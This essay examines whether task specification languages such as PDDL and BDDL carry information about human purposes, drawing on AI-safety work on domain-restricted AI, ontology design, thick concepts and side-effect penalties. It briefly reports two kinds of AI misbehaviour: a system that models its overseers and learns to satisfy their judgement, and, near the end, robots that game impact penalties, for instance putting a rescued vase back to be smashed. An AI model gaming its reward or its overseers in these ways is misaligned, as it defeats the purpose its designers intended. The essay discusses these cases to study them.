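# Human purposes in the vocabulary of task specification languages

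## Task languages and the question of what they carry

A task specification language is a vocabulary, with rules for combining and interpreting its words, that people use to tell a machine what counts as doing a task. The dial of a washing machine is a very small example. Engineers use larger languages to state problems for scheduling and logistics software, and plain English typed to a chatbot is larger still. The designer of such a language decides which things it names, and those names limit what a user can easily ask for.

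The subject comes up in AI safety because some researchers hope to build capable AI that knows a great deal about subjects such as physics or chemistry but little about people. Someone would still have to give such a system its tasks in a language that people had made for their own purposes. It is an open question whether any language rich enough to state worthwhile tasks must therefore contain compressed information about human interests.

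### A small task in PDDL

The Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, is a good example to study because almost everything in it is explicit. A committee led by the computer scientist Drew McDermott wrote it for a 1998 competition between planners, which are programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. The committee wanted the planners to attempt the same problems in the same notation.

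*PDDL*, the manual for the language (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), begins with an example in which someone has a briefcase and a dictionary at home, with a paycheck inside the briefcase. The briefcase and the dictionary should end up at the office, and the paycheck should stay at home.

A PDDL description of this has two parts. The first part, the domain, supplies the vocabulary: types of thing (locations and physical objects), predicates (`at` holds when an object is at a location, `in` when an object is inside the briefcase) and three actions. Each action has an effect and may have a precondition. Moving the briefcase requires it to be at the starting point and the destination to be somewhere else. Afterwards, the briefcase and everything inside it are at the destination. The other two actions put an object into the briefcase and take one out. The second part, the problem, lists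 the particular objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal, here `(and (at B office) (at D office) (at P home))`.

Three steps solve the problem: taking the paycheck out of the briefcase, putting the dictionary in, and moving the briefcase. A plan is a solution if each action is possible when its turn comes and the goal formula is true at the end. This plan meets both requirements, even though the dictionary is still shut in the briefcase and the paycheck could be lying on the floor. The manual calls the problem "get-paid", although the goal leaves the paycheck at home and doesn't involve anyone being paid. The name is informative to a human reader, but the planner uses it only as a label.

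Ghallab and colleagues wanted PDDL to express only what they called the "physics" of a domain: its predicates, the possible actions and their effects. They left out "advice", meaning hints about which action to try for which goal. Most planners need such hints, but each needs different ones, and a shared notation that favoured one planner's hints would have spoiled the comparison between planners. The committee remarked on the "almost perverse aura of neutrality" that resulted. In *PDDL2.1*, which extended the language for the 2002 competition, Fox and Long give the principle in McDermott's short form, "physics, not advice".

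In the maxim, "physics" refers to things like the paycheck and the office in the briefcase domain, not to particles and forces. PDDL is neutral between planners, but the maxim does not address whether it is neutral between purposes. Fox and Long concede that any model simplifies and abstracts, so that "no model can be claimed to be purely physics". This limits what a user can ask for. In one of their examples, a truck and a car drive between European cities, and the domain keeps a running total of the fuel each has burned. A user can ask for the plan that burns the least fuel, or count the car's fuel double, but cannot ask for the plan that covers the least distance, because the domain's author did not record distance.

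In the 1998 language, a domain file could include users' concerns as well as the physics. Users could write them as safety constraints, which are conditions that a plan must not newly violate. The manual gives an example that would matter to a computer's owner, forbidding a software robot to delete files that nobody has backed up on tape.

### Machines that know little about people

A domain-restricted AI reasons well about a limited subject and knows little outside it. The kind relevant here knows little about people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) use "human models" to mean both learned models of human preferences and models that imitate other parts of human thought or behaviour. They urge more work on safe AI that doesn't use such models, mainly because a system that models its overseers may learn to satisfy their judgement instead of doing the job well.

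The idea is older than their essay. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, describes an AI whose designers keep it from modelling minds in more detail than a short approved list allows. ("Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out the tasks its users set.) Such an AI could still be extremely good with material objects and technology, and the entry treats the restriction as one of few candidates for making an AI safer without making it useless. It also calls the restriction very severe, partly because a machine that understands nothing of minds has a harder time working out what a command is for. A commenter on the entry thought people were unlikely to accept so large a loss of usefulness, and that a system that stays under control only until it starts thinking about people probably has a deeper flaw.

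Some AI systems are already trained on restricted data, though nobody built them for safety. The Simons Foundation's *These New AI Models Are Trained on Physics, Not Words* (2025) describes two. Walrus was trained on 15 terabytes of data on fluids and fluidlike systems, ranging from merging neutron stars to acoustic waves. AION-1 was trained on more than 200 million observations of stars, quasars and galaxies. Both are far narrower than the AI that Kumar and Garrabrant have in mind, since they predict and reconstruct data rather than design things. Users therefore need to convey little when they set a task. An astronomer can give AION-1 a blurred image of a galaxy, with hardly any words, and get back more information about that galaxy.

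A system that could design a reactor or a drug would need a wider channel for receiving tasks. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* classes the behaviorist genie as an advanced AI that pursues limited goals given by its users, so receiving tasks is part of its definition. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that a system that models people can use that knowledge to work out what would be useful. If a system lacks that knowledge, someone has to turn each useful task into a well-specified, human-independent one, meaning a task whose success condition anyone could state and check without reference to people. This has to be done by a person or by another system that does not model people.

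### What seemingly independent tasks leak

Kumar and Garrabrant raise a doubt about their own proposal in a passage headed "Implicit Human Models". They write that even tasks that look independent of people "leak at least a little information about their origins in human motivations".

The first example is a mass transit system for a new city. People will ride in it, so it is hard to specify the task without modelling people. Engineers could try by describing the problem as a graph, with nodes, permitted links, hourly demand between each pair of nodes, and a quantity to minimise. No word in the file would mean "passenger", but demand would rise on weekday mornings and late afternoons, the limit on acceleration would suit a standing body, and the objective function would penalise waiting. The file would therefore still contain a fairly good outline of a commuter, even if the system using it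 had no concept of one.

Kumar and Garrabrant hold that even abstract puzzles contain information about the people who made them, especially when someone has tuned the puzzles to encode a more obviously human problem. They do not say how much information the puzzles contain, or whether a machine could use it.

An experiment on PDDL, run for other reasons, gives a partial answer. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new planning tasks in eight standard domains, then made a copy of each with random strings in place of the names of all actions, predicates and objects. The change doesn't affect classical planners, which use only the formal structure, but language models did worse. In an updated version of the study, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the original tasks and 231 of the renamed ones, while OpenAI's GPT-5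 solved 205 and 152. So the names helped, at least in that set-up. But when Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, had language models write planning programs instead of plans, the programs were better without the names in several settings.

In its written reasoning, Gemini consistently identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone, with every name scrambled, but never the other four. It recognised Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse, from the pattern of a grid and things that move when pushed. A puzzle's structure can therefore point to its human source even after every meaningful word has been removed. But Gemini's training text presumably mentioned Sokoban many times. A model trained only on fluid dynamics would have nothing to match the same structure with. How much a task reveals depends on what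 the receiver has already learned, which the word "leak" tends to obscure.

### Four places where information about people can sit

The transit file and the scrambled puzzle reveal their origins in different ways, and arguments about task languages often go wrong by conflating them. Information about people can be in the vocabulary, in the choice of which sentence to issue, in the interpretation of the words, or in the check that decides whether the machine has succeeded. The command "paint all cars pink", from Yudkowsky's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016), contains such information in all four places.

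The language has a short word for cars but none for objects weighing between one and two tonnes or for objects containing rubber, though it could have had either. It also has the word "pink", which names a category that depends on human colour vision, since no single wavelength of light is pink. These categories are part of the vocabulary even if nobody ever uses the language to ask for anything.

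Choosing a sentence is separate from choosing the vocabulary. Suppose the language has 8 verbs, 64 kinds of object and 8 colours, so that it can form 8 × 64 × 8 = 4,096 commands of this pattern. If the machine had no reason to expect one command more than another, receiving this one gives it 12 bits of information, because 2 to the power of 12 is 4,096. If the user only ever asks for pink cars, it gives far less. The 12 bits come from whoever chose the command, regardless of where the vocabulary came from. PDDL makes roughly this separation by putting the vocabulary in the domain file and the particular request in the problem file.

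The words in a task specification also have to refer to something, and it is not obvious whether "car" includes a toy car, a wreck or a half-built chassis on the assembly line. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that paints everything pink to avoid missing anything that might be a car, and another that uses cheaper white paint because white looks pink under pink light. Showing the machine an example does not settle what is meant. If a programmer holds a picture of a pink car up to a webcam and says "do this", the machine receives a field of pixels, and the goal might be pink cars, pinker pixels or more pictures from the programmer. The spelling of the word does not help either. In a 1976 passage reproduced in the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023), McDermott, who later chaired the PDDL committee, warned researchers against calling part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He told them to call it "G0034"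 and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood. He was writing about parts of programs, but the same test can be applied to a predicate called `car`.

The check could be a formula requiring every car to reflect light within a certain range, which a camera could verify. The machine would pass even if it had run over several owners or used a poisonous paint because it was cheap. Yudkowsky counts both as failures, as anyone would, although the command mentions neither people nor poison. If a person inspects the result instead, the machine fails, because the inspector applies many standards that nobody wrote down. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, went further in a comment on Yudkowsky's page. He would have the machine treat the command as evidence about which steps the user would approve of, which puts nearly all the human content into the check and little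 into the words.

Christiano's version suggests that information can move from a task language's vocabulary into the descriptions its users write. If the word "car" is removed, the user must describe cars by shape and material, and the information the word held is now in a much longer sentence. A designer who claims that a language is free of human concepts may only have moved them into the users' descriptions.

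### The positions

An engineered ontology is a computer system's explicit list of the kinds of things and relations it can represent. Some engineers and philosophers hold that people build every such list for some human use, and that the use shapes the list. Others argue that nobody can define words such as "safe", "useful" and "complete" without human standards. Some philosophers of language hold that task words get their meaning from human practice, whatever definitions a machine may store. Critics of interface design argue that menus and forms express their designers' interests. By contrast, some think human purposes can stay outside the language, with the people who choose what to ask. STEM AI, a proposal to confine advanced AI to science and engineering, depends on something like this being true. Some researchers hold that certain categories belong to the world and not only to us, so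 a very different learner would arrive at them too.

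## The view that every engineered ontology is built for a human use

An engineer could sort the contents of the world in endless ways, but an ontology has room for only a few of them. Chandrasekaran, Josephson and Benjamins, in their 1999 survey *What Are Ontologies, and Why Do We Need Them?*, give the example that an ontology for choosing pesticides would cover different aspects of fruit from one for helping chefs. They accept that the kinds of things that exist presumably don't depend on anyone's goals, but an engineer's selection from them does.

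A strong argument for the view is that engineers need a human use in mind to decide what an ontology should include. A complete description of a single pear would never end, and every sentence of it would be true, so an engineer can't use truth to decide where to stop. Usefulness would work, but a thing is only useful to someone, for something. An engineer who includes more to stay neutral is still making a selection, and one who includes less has to decide what is dispensable, which also depends on the use. The same applies to software that nobody would call an ontology. A payroll program includes employees and salaries but not eye colours, because it is used to pay people.

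Chandrasekaran and colleagues compare four systems that start from a top category like "thing" but already differ at the next level down. WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, divides things into living and non-living. Cyc, a long-running project to write down common sense for computers, divides them into individual objects, intangible things and represented things. If the world dictated the categories, one might expect engineers to agree at least on the most general ones. These differences are therefore some evidence that it doesn't, but I wouldn't put too much weight on them.

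Not all the builders were trying to make a general-purpose ontology. Ontology builders also agree on many things, for example that objects have properties and parts and that events cause other events.

### Two senses of ontological commitment

Engineers took the terms "ontology" and "ontological commitment" from philosophy, but they use the second differently. In his 1948 essay "On What There Is", the philosopher W. V. Quine proposed finding out what a theory requires to exist by putting it into logical notation and asking what its variables must range over for the theory to be true. Anyone who holds that there is a prime number between 20 and 25 is committed to numbers, whatever their reasons. A botanist and a greengrocer whose theories can be true only if pears exist have the same commitment to pears.

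In *Toward Principles for the Design of Ontologies Used for Knowledge Sharing*, Gruber (1993) treats commitments to an ontology as agreements to use its vocabulary coherently and consistently. A program commits to the ontology if its observable behaviour is consistent with the definitions. The program doesn't have to answer every question expressible in that vocabulary, and it can store its knowledge in any form. In *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications*, Gruber (1993) adds that the programmers are really the ones who commit to using the terms consistently.

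The view gets much of its plausibility from Gruber's sense of "ontology". People make agreements for reasons, so if an ontology consists of agreements, every part of it has a human reason behind it almost by definition. Nothing similar follows from Quine's sense, in which the purposes of the botanist and the greengrocer are irrelevant. Every useful program has ontological commitments, but it doesn't follow in either sense that the things in its ontology (pears, lengths, employees) themselves depend on human interests.

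### Gruber's criteria and the definition of a length

Gruber's subject was ontologies that let programs share knowledge. He wanted criteria "founded on the purpose of the resulting artifact", not on prior ideas of what is natural or true, and he proposed five:

- **Clarity.** Definitions should communicate the intended meaning and be objective, and where possible they should be complete and in logical form.
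- **Coherence.** Nothing that follows from the axioms should contradict a definition, including the informal definitions in the documentation.
- **Extendibility.** Users should be able to add terms for new uses without revising the old ones.
- **Minimal encoding bias.** The designer should not choose a representation just because it suits a notation or a computer.
- **Minimal ontological commitment.** The ontology should contain as few claims about the world as will support the intended sharing of knowledge.

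He tries these out on physical quantities, such as 3 metres or 80 kilometres per hour, which engineering programs need to exchange. Version 1, which Gruber sets up in order to criticise, defines a quantity as a pair: a magnitude and a unit. The magnitude must be a `double-float`, a computer format that stores numbers to a limited precision. The unit must be one of seven: metre, second, kilogram, ampere, kelvin, mole or candela.

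The definition is clear and consistent, but `double-float` introduces encoding bias because it describes how a computer stores a number, which has nothing to do with lengths. The list of units is a less obvious case of the same bias, because what engineers mean by a length doesn't depend on the units they use. The list also makes the ontology hard to extend, since someone who works in feet would have to change the definition of a physical quantity.

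Version 2 removes both restrictions. A magnitude can be any real number, with room for vectors later. Units become their own class, which users can add to, and two operators build new units from existing ones. Metres per second, for example, is the metre multiplied by the second to the power of −1. But because version 2 treats a quantity as a pair of a number and a unit, (6, foot) and (2, yard) are different quantities, even though six feet and two yards are the same length. Version 3 fixes this by making the magnitude depend on the unit in which someone asks for it. A single length then has the magnitude 6 in feet and 2 in yards.

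The axioms of version 2 were consistent with each other but contradicted what engineers mean by a length. Gruber notes that there is no mechanical way to check for such a conflict. A person has to work out what follows from the axioms and compare it with what they intended.

Nobody can apply the fifth criterion without knowing what the ontology is for, because Gruber defines the minimum as whatever is "sufficient to support the intended knowledge sharing activities". This criterion matters most for the view because it sounds neutral. In Gruber's example, he adds an axiom that every quantity has a magnitude in every unit of the right dimension, so a length has a magnitude in yards but not in seconds. Programs that accept the axiom can convert units. Gruber thinks the axiom is worth the increase in commitment because it makes the theory more useful. It is part of the minimum for engineers who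 need to convert units, but would be surplus for a group who all work in metres.

The same criteria led him to a different design for bibliographies. He kept whole-number years in that ontology, although a year is also a unit, because bibliographic references conventionally give the year as a whole number. He concluded that the quality of a design depends partly on the applications its designer expects.

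### A vocabulary for housework

For *BEHAVIOR-1K*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked people what they would like robots to do for them, and used the answers to choose a set of household activities for testing robots in simulation.

Three time-use surveys, which record how people spend their days, supplied 540 candidate activities, and the how-to website WikiHow supplied more than 180,000 article titles. The team removed duplicates and anything the simulator or the language couldn't handle, which left 2,090 activities. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, 1,461 people rated activities from 1 to 10 by how much they wanted a robot to do them. Each activity received 50 ratings. The averages ranged from 1.9 to 9.3, with a mean of 5.16. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor scored highest, and games scored lowest. The final thousand consists of the 909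 activities with the highest scores and 91 from an earlier version of the benchmark.

It is hard to think of a more direct way to turn what people want into a machine's vocabulary, but the team excluded activities the simulator could not handle before surveying anyone. It dropped steaming clothes, sweetening food (a robot would have to taste it) and every activity that involves other people or live animals. A respondent who mainly wanted help lifting an elderly parent could not say so. Only about 6% of respondents reported a disability, and Li and colleagues suggest surveying disabled and elderly people separately in future.

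For the definitions, the team collected five WikiHow articles for each activity and extracted the physical objects they mention. Crowdworkers matched the objects to WordNet categories. Laypeople then wrote one definition per activity in BDDL, the BEHAVIOR Domain Definition Language. BDDL looks much like PDDL, but as Stanford's *The BEHAVIOR Dataset of Activity Definitions and BDDL* explains, it has no symbols for actions. A definition lists the objects, the initial conditions and the final conditions, and the robot has to work out how to get from the first set of conditions to the second.

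### Baking sugar cookies, symbol by symbol

In the definition for baking sugar cookies, the kitchen contains flour in a sack, a raw egg in the refrigerator, melted butter in a jar, an electric mixer, an oven and a cookie sheet. Six cookies are on the list of objects with the mark `future`, because they don't exist yet. The goal is that all six are `real` and that the following holds (with the names shortened):

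```
(forall (?c - sugar_cookie)
   (and (cooked ?c) (ontop ?c cookie_sheet)))
```

| Symbol | What the simulator does with it | What reflects household life |
|---|---|---|
| `forall`, `and` | Applies ordinary logic | Nothing |
| `ontop` | Tests whether two objects touch and one is directly below the other | Hardly anything: a stone on a rock would pass |
| `sugar_cookie`, `cookie_sheet` | Selects suitable 3D models | The decision to have these categories at all |
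| `real` | Tests whether the cookie exists yet | The recipe that brings it into existence |
| `cooked` | Tests whether the highest temperature so far lies between a "cooked" and a "burnt" threshold | Both thresholds, and the list of cookable things |

Temperature is a physical quantity, and a thermometer could carry out the test for `cooked`, but human annotators set the thresholds by hand: 58 °C for squash, 63 °C for crab and meatballs, 74 °C for a chicken leg. They set them for the categories that the language model GPT-3 had classed as cookable when asked about each one. US food-safety authorities recommend 74 °C for poultry because it kills bacteria such as salmonella. If the annotators took the figure from there, it reflects what makes people ill. But Li and colleagues give no source for the temperatures, and the same authorities recommend 71 °C for minced meat rather than 63 °C, so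 the annotators can't have followed official advice throughout.

The cookies come from a transition rule, which replaces ingredients with a product when set conditions are met. The team uses such rules for processes that are too complex to simulate. One of them turns strawberries, ice, lemon juice and agave in a blender into a smoothie. The PDDL committee's maxim was "physics, not advice", and in BDDL's simulator the physics includes recipes like this one, which work like laws of nature for the robot.

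For many other predicates, the researchers set default thresholds. A cloth is soaked once it has absorbed more than 50 simulated particles of liquid, and a door is open once its hinge has moved more than 5% of its range. In the earlier version of the benchmark, a robot could complete a task by opening a window a crack. As with the six feet and two yards, the logic was sound, and the problem appeared only when someone compared the definition with what people normally mean. The team then gave `open` a separate opposite, `closed`, so that a window can be neither.

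Roboticists now use these formulas to rank robots. For a challenge in 2025, Stanford selected 50 of the activities and supplied 10,000 demonstrations, more than 1,200 hours of people operating simulated robots by remote control. Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks the entries by Q-score, the fraction of a task's sub-goals that a robot achieves. The winning team, Robot Learning Collective, scored about 0.26. For the 2026 challenge, Stanford doubled the number of activities and demonstrations and kept the partial credit for BDDL sub-goals. Entrants can therefore train robots to do housework from human demonstrations, with BDDL used only to score the results. The competitions don't test how much a machine could learn about people from the BDDL vocabulary alone.

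### The interaction problem

If the use shapes the vocabulary, a vocabulary made for one use should often work badly for another. Builders of expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge to problems such as diagnosis, encountered this problem in the 1980s. Tom Bylander and B. Chandrasekaran called it the interaction problem in a workshop paper (AAAI, *Proceedings of the Knowledge Acquisition for Knowledge-Based Systems Workshop*, 1986). They argued that the best way to represent knowledge depends heavily on the problem and on the program's inference strategy. Suppose a mechanic knows that worn belts squeal. An engineer building a program to diagnose faults would write a rule that infers a worn belt from a squeal. If the program schedules maintenance instead, the squeal hardly matters, and the engineer would record how many hours a belt lasts.

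Gruber hoped instead for libraries of knowledge that many programs could reuse, though he called the usefulness of common ontologies a hypothesis. Chandrasekaran and colleagues partly agreed. Their 1999 survey describes manufacturers of electronic devices using a shared vocabulary for their catalogues, which automated design systems could read. But they also think an ontology is unlikely to serve widely divergent tasks, and they call this a truism. They suggest stating the assumptions of each problem-solving method explicitly, for instance that it only works if the ontology represents causal processes as discrete steps. An engineer could then check whether a given ontology suits the method.

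There is some evidence for each position. Gruber's colleague Yves Peligry wrote a program that converts units using the ontology of physical quantities, and it works the same way whether the lengths belong to bridges or trousers. BEHAVIOR-1K gives some support to the view that an ontology depends on its use. The team took 1,538 categories from WordNet, which other people had built for other purposes, and had to add 1,426 of its own, nearly half of the total. Some of the additions were made to suit the simulator. Every substance has its own container category, for example, partly because simulating a liquid takes a lot of computation and a robot that is putting away groceries only needs the bottle.

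Reuse also makes it harder to infer a vocabulary's purpose from its terms, because the more purposes a term serves, the weaker the evidence it gives for any one of them. Almost every engineering vocabulary has a term for length, so its presence is no clue to what the engineers are building, but a term for cookie sheets is a much better clue.

### From the purpose of a term to its content

All this supports the claim that people choose the terms of an ontology for a use. The further claim that the terms carry information about that use needs a separate argument, because a purpose can guide someone's choice of a term without being reflected in it. Gruber's clarity criterion relies on this difference. He writes that the motive for defining a concept may come from a social situation, but the definition should be independent of that situation.

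The seven units in his version 1 include an example of each kind. French reformers introduced the metre in the 1790s, partly so that trade would have a common measure. It is now defined as the distance light travels in a certain fraction of a second, which has no connection to trade. At most, someone could guess the rough size of its users from its length. The candela, however, measures the intensity of light as human eyes respond to it, so green light counts for more than red light of the same power, and infrared isn't counted at all. A machine with the full definition, including the weights for each colour, would have data about human eyes.

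BDDL has both kinds too. Stanford's *BEHAVIOR Tasks* gives the definition for assembling gift baskets, whose goal is that each of four baskets contains a candle, a cheese, a cookie and a bow. Apart from the title, the definition contains nothing about giving, such as a recipient or an occasion, and a robot can succeed with the items in any arrangement inside the baskets. Human readers can guess the purpose because they already know about presents. The instructions to annotators say that an object is breakable if a human could break it by dropping it on the floor, but the ontology records only that objects such as wine bottles are breakable.

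The goal formulas don't include the survey scores either. Someone who knew all 2,090 candidates could infer from an activity's presence only that it had been selected. A little under half were, so its presence gives about one bit of information (the base-2 logarithm of 2,090/1,000 is 1.06). Choosing those 2,090 from everything a robot could physically do must have been far more selective, but there is no list of the alternatives, so the figure can't be calculated.

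Defenders of the view can find a reply in one of Gruber's footnotes. Some terms are primitive, meaning that axioms cannot fully define them, and their users have to rely on documentation and shared background knowledge. `Unit-of-measure` is primitive because the metre is a unit purely by convention. For human users, then, part of the content comes from a shared human life, and a machine that has only the axioms doesn't receive that part. It does receive occasional numbers, such as the 74 °C for chicken legs. A machine that had only information about thermodynamics could only apply that number. If it also had some information about microbiology, it might infer that the temperature is high enough to kill salmonella, which would be a clue about who was going to eat the chicken.

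## The view that "safe", "useful" and "complete" cannot be defined without human standards

BDDL's test for `cooked` requires only a temperature reading once someone has chosen the threshold. Judging whether a result is safe, useful or complete seems to require more than a measurement. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that no description in neutral terms, such as those of physics or logic, would pick out the right cases. If they are right, a task language that includes these words must rely on human standards.

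Logicians and computer scientists have exact definitions of "safe" and "complete", and a nearly exact one of "useful". These definitions stop looking like counterexamples to the view that the terms depend on human standards once someone tries to use them.

### What the technical definitions leave open

In the theory of program verification, a run of a program is an endless sequence of states, and a property is a set of such runs. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, call a property P a safety property if every run outside P begins with a finite sequence of states that no continuation can turn into a run in P. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, calls that opening sequence a "bad prefix". For instance, if two programs must never write to the same file at once, a run has failed as soon as they do.

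The definition puts no other restriction on the bad event. "The smoke alarm never sounds" and "the robot never helps anyone" are both safety properties. Anyone certifying an AI system against a formal safety specification therefore still has to say which events are bad. Alpern and Schneider thought it naive to hope for a proof that their definition was correct, because "good things" and "bad things" are "not well-defined concepts".

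A liveness property, the counterpart to a safety property, requires that something good eventually happens, so any finite stretch of behaviour can still be continued into a run that satisfies it. This covers part of what people mean by "useful", since a program that does nothing is no use. But "the smoke alarm eventually sounds" is a liveness property even when there is no fire and sounding the alarm is not useful.

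Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards, offers a closer equivalent. The value of a state is the most reward the program could expect to collect from there, usually with later rewards counting for less. Having a full bucket has a high value whether the program is rewarded for watering plants or for soaking carpets. The definition works with any reward function, so it can't help anyone choose one.

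A proof system is complete if it can prove every statement that is true under all interpretations, and a search procedure is complete if it finds a solution whenever one exists. A complete planner would always solve the briefcase problem, but it could leave the paycheck on the floor, because the goal formula doesn't rule that out. People who ask for a complete repair or a complete report usually want nothing important to be missing.

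Economists call a contract complete if it settles what the parties should do in every eventuality. According to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), all contracts would be complete if people shared all their information and could analyse, draft and enforce at no cost. In practice, parties sometimes leave terms open on purpose and renegotiate when they know more. The paper suggests that designers of reward functions face the same choice.

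All these definitions depend on a list of bad events, a reward function or a goal that comes from outside the definition. Few would dispute that people supply these. The contested claim is that no neutral description, however long, could specify them.

### McDowell's outsider

Philosophers have argued about this mostly using examples like "cruel" and "rude". These words express thick concepts, which combine evaluation with description, whereas "bad" expresses a thin one. Almost anything can be bad, but an act can be rude only if it has something to do with causing offence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the label "thick" to Bernard Williams's 1985 book *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*.

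"Safe" is arguably thick too, since someone who calls a ladder safe both describes it as unlikely to collapse and approves it for use. "Useful" is more like "good" in "a good knife", and philosophers disagree about whether that use of "good" is thick. "Complete" is the least evaluative of the three, since calling a set of teaspoons complete may mean only that all six are there.

The disentangling argument, which philosophers usually credit to John McDowell, is meant to show that nobody can separate the two elements. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, it has two premises and a conclusion:

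1. If an evaluative concept could be split into a neutral description that covers exactly the same cases and an evaluation of those cases, then someone could learn which cases it covers without understanding the evaluation.
2. Nobody could learn this without understanding the evaluation.
3. So the concept can't be split in this way.

McDowell supports the second premise by imagining an outsider who doesn't share a community's values and tries to predict how its members will use one of their words. Suppose the word is "cruel" and the outsider has a list of cases described in neutral terms. Margaret Little's examples are teasing someone who is easily hurt, kicking a dog and accidentally leaving a friend off the guest list for a party. Defining "cruel" as "causes pain" would wrongly include a spinal tap. "Causes pain for no medical reason" would exclude the spinal tap but wrongly include a hard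 training session. McDowell's point is that, however many exceptions the outsider adds, there may be no neutral way of grouping just the cruel cases. The outsider would then have no rule for classifying new cases.

The same thing could happen with "safe". A machine might learn from physical descriptions that a warm bath is safe but the same bath with a baby alone in it is not, and that a parked car is safe but not with a dog inside on a hot day. The two cases in each pair differ physically, but it is much harder to state what the unsafe cases have in common without mentioning what might happen to the baby or the dog, and why that would be bad.

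McDowell accepts that two acts can't differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some neutral respect, a relation philosophers call supervenience. But supervenience doesn't guarantee that all cruel acts are alike in some neutral respect.

Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, shows that the disentangling argument rules out less than many of its users suppose. It works against the analysis on which an act is tactful if it has a fully specified neutral feature T and is good because of T, since an outsider could then predict how insiders use the word by looking for T. But a defender of analysis could say instead that a tactful act is good because of some neutral features, which the word specifies only as having to do with showing concern for other people's feelings. An outsider who knew only this much couldn't predict how insiders would use the word, yet the description and the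 evaluation would still be separate parts of its meaning.

"Safe" could have a similar structure. A designer could specify that it concerns injury or damage, and leave people to decide which risks are acceptable. That judgment would fall outside the neutral vocabulary, but the neutral part would still supply much of the definition.

### Shapelessness, and why "horse" matters

McDowell explains the outsider's failure with a stronger claim, which philosophers call the shapelessness thesis. As Väyrynen states it in *Shapelessness in Context*, the things, actual and possible, to which an evaluative term correctly applies have no real similarity in common that people can state and understand in non-evaluative terms. The thesis is meant to rule out even similarities that are not part of the term's meaning. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O, although nobody could have learned this from the meaning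 of "water". If the thesis is true, nobody will make a similar discovery about cruelty.

Philosophers disagree about whether the shapelessness thesis is true. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith 2000) describes someone who judges it wrong to break a promise, changes their mind on learning that this saved a life, and changes it back on learning that more lives were lost as a result. Each reversal follows from a descriptive fact. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that people learn moral words from a limited number of cases and then apply them to new ones, which would be a mystery if the cases had no descriptive pattern. Tsu, in *Shapelessness and predication*, finds no compelling argument against shapelessness in their work. Roberts thinks that anyone who regards thick concepts as unanalysable must accept the thesis, but says neither side has a decisive argument.

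Väyrynen questions whether the thesis has anything special to do with values. He grants that nobody can predict the use of "cruel" from neutral descriptions of past cases, but philosophers have also failed to define "horse" or "red" without relying on those words. "Painful" seems to be another example, and he doesn't count it as evaluative. Biologists' terms for bodily structures may be another, since the same structure can develop despite changes in the underlying genes or molecules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* makes a related point about "probability", "truth" and "knowledge", which people have spent whole careers trying and failing to define. Väyrynen concludes that the outsider's failure to predict a word's use shows at most that its application can't be captured in terms that don't rely on that word.

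Roberts could reply that all animals share the non-evaluative property of being animals, even if they have nothing in common that a more basic science could state, while cruel acts share only their cruelty. This reply separates "animal" from "cruel" only for someone who already accepts that cruelty is an evaluative property. It therefore can't be used to infer that a word is evaluative from the fact that nobody can define it.

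McDowell could accept Väyrynen's examples and draw a broader conclusion. He thinks that even continuing a series of numbers depends on inclinations people acquire through training. If so, "horse" would depend on human practice too, but this argument would apply to language in general and give "safe" no special status.

Väyrynen's reply implies that the designer of a task language can't conclude that "safe" contains human values just because nobody can define it, since nobody can define "horse" either. But if the names of ordinary objects can't be defined in more basic terms, a language built up from physics would struggle with `car` as well as with `safe`.

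Väyrynen also points out that context often settles what seemed to need a definition. Suppose "selfish" means preferring one's own happiness to a sufficiently greater happiness for others. Once the context fixes how much greater, all selfish acts share a feature that an outsider could grasp. "Safe" often works like this in engineering. Once an authority has decided how much risk to tolerate, as with the cooking temperature for chicken, the test for safety doesn't have to include the human standard.

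### Trying to protect a vase without mentioning its value

AI researchers have tried to avoid these decisions. In a standard example, a designer rewards a robot for crossing a room quickly but forgets about a vase on the shortest path. No one could list every object a robot shouldn't break, so researchers looked for an impact measure, a general penalty for changing the world more than the task requires.

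*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts a penalty for side effects from the task reward. At each step the robot receives r − βd, where r is the task reward, d measures how far the current state departs from a baseline state, and β is the penalty's weight. The penalty should make the robot walk around a vase without stopping it from breaking eggs for an omelette.

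Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss of options across all N states of the world:

```
d = (1/N) × sum over all states s of
    max( R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0 )
```

In the simplest version, R(x, s) is 1 if the robot can get from x to s and 0 if it can't. A world with two positions for the robot and a vase that is either whole or broken has four states. Before the vase breaks, the robot can reach all four. Afterwards it can reach only the two in which the vase is broken, so d is 2/4, or 0.5. If a detour around the vase loses the robot 1 point, it will take the detour as long as β is above 2. If an omelette earns 50 points and breaking the eggs has the same impact of 0.5, the robot will cook as long as β is below 100.

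The choice of baseline mattered a great deal. Krakovna and colleagues tested a sushi restaurant in which a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, the robot took the dish off the belt, because a customer eating sushi is an irreversible change. When the baseline was what would have happened if the robot had never acted, the robot earned its reward for rescuing a vase from a belt and then, under several versions of the penalty, put the vase back to be smashed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removed both faults. But doing nothing is a poor baseline for a car on a winding road, because the car would crash and the robot would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it.

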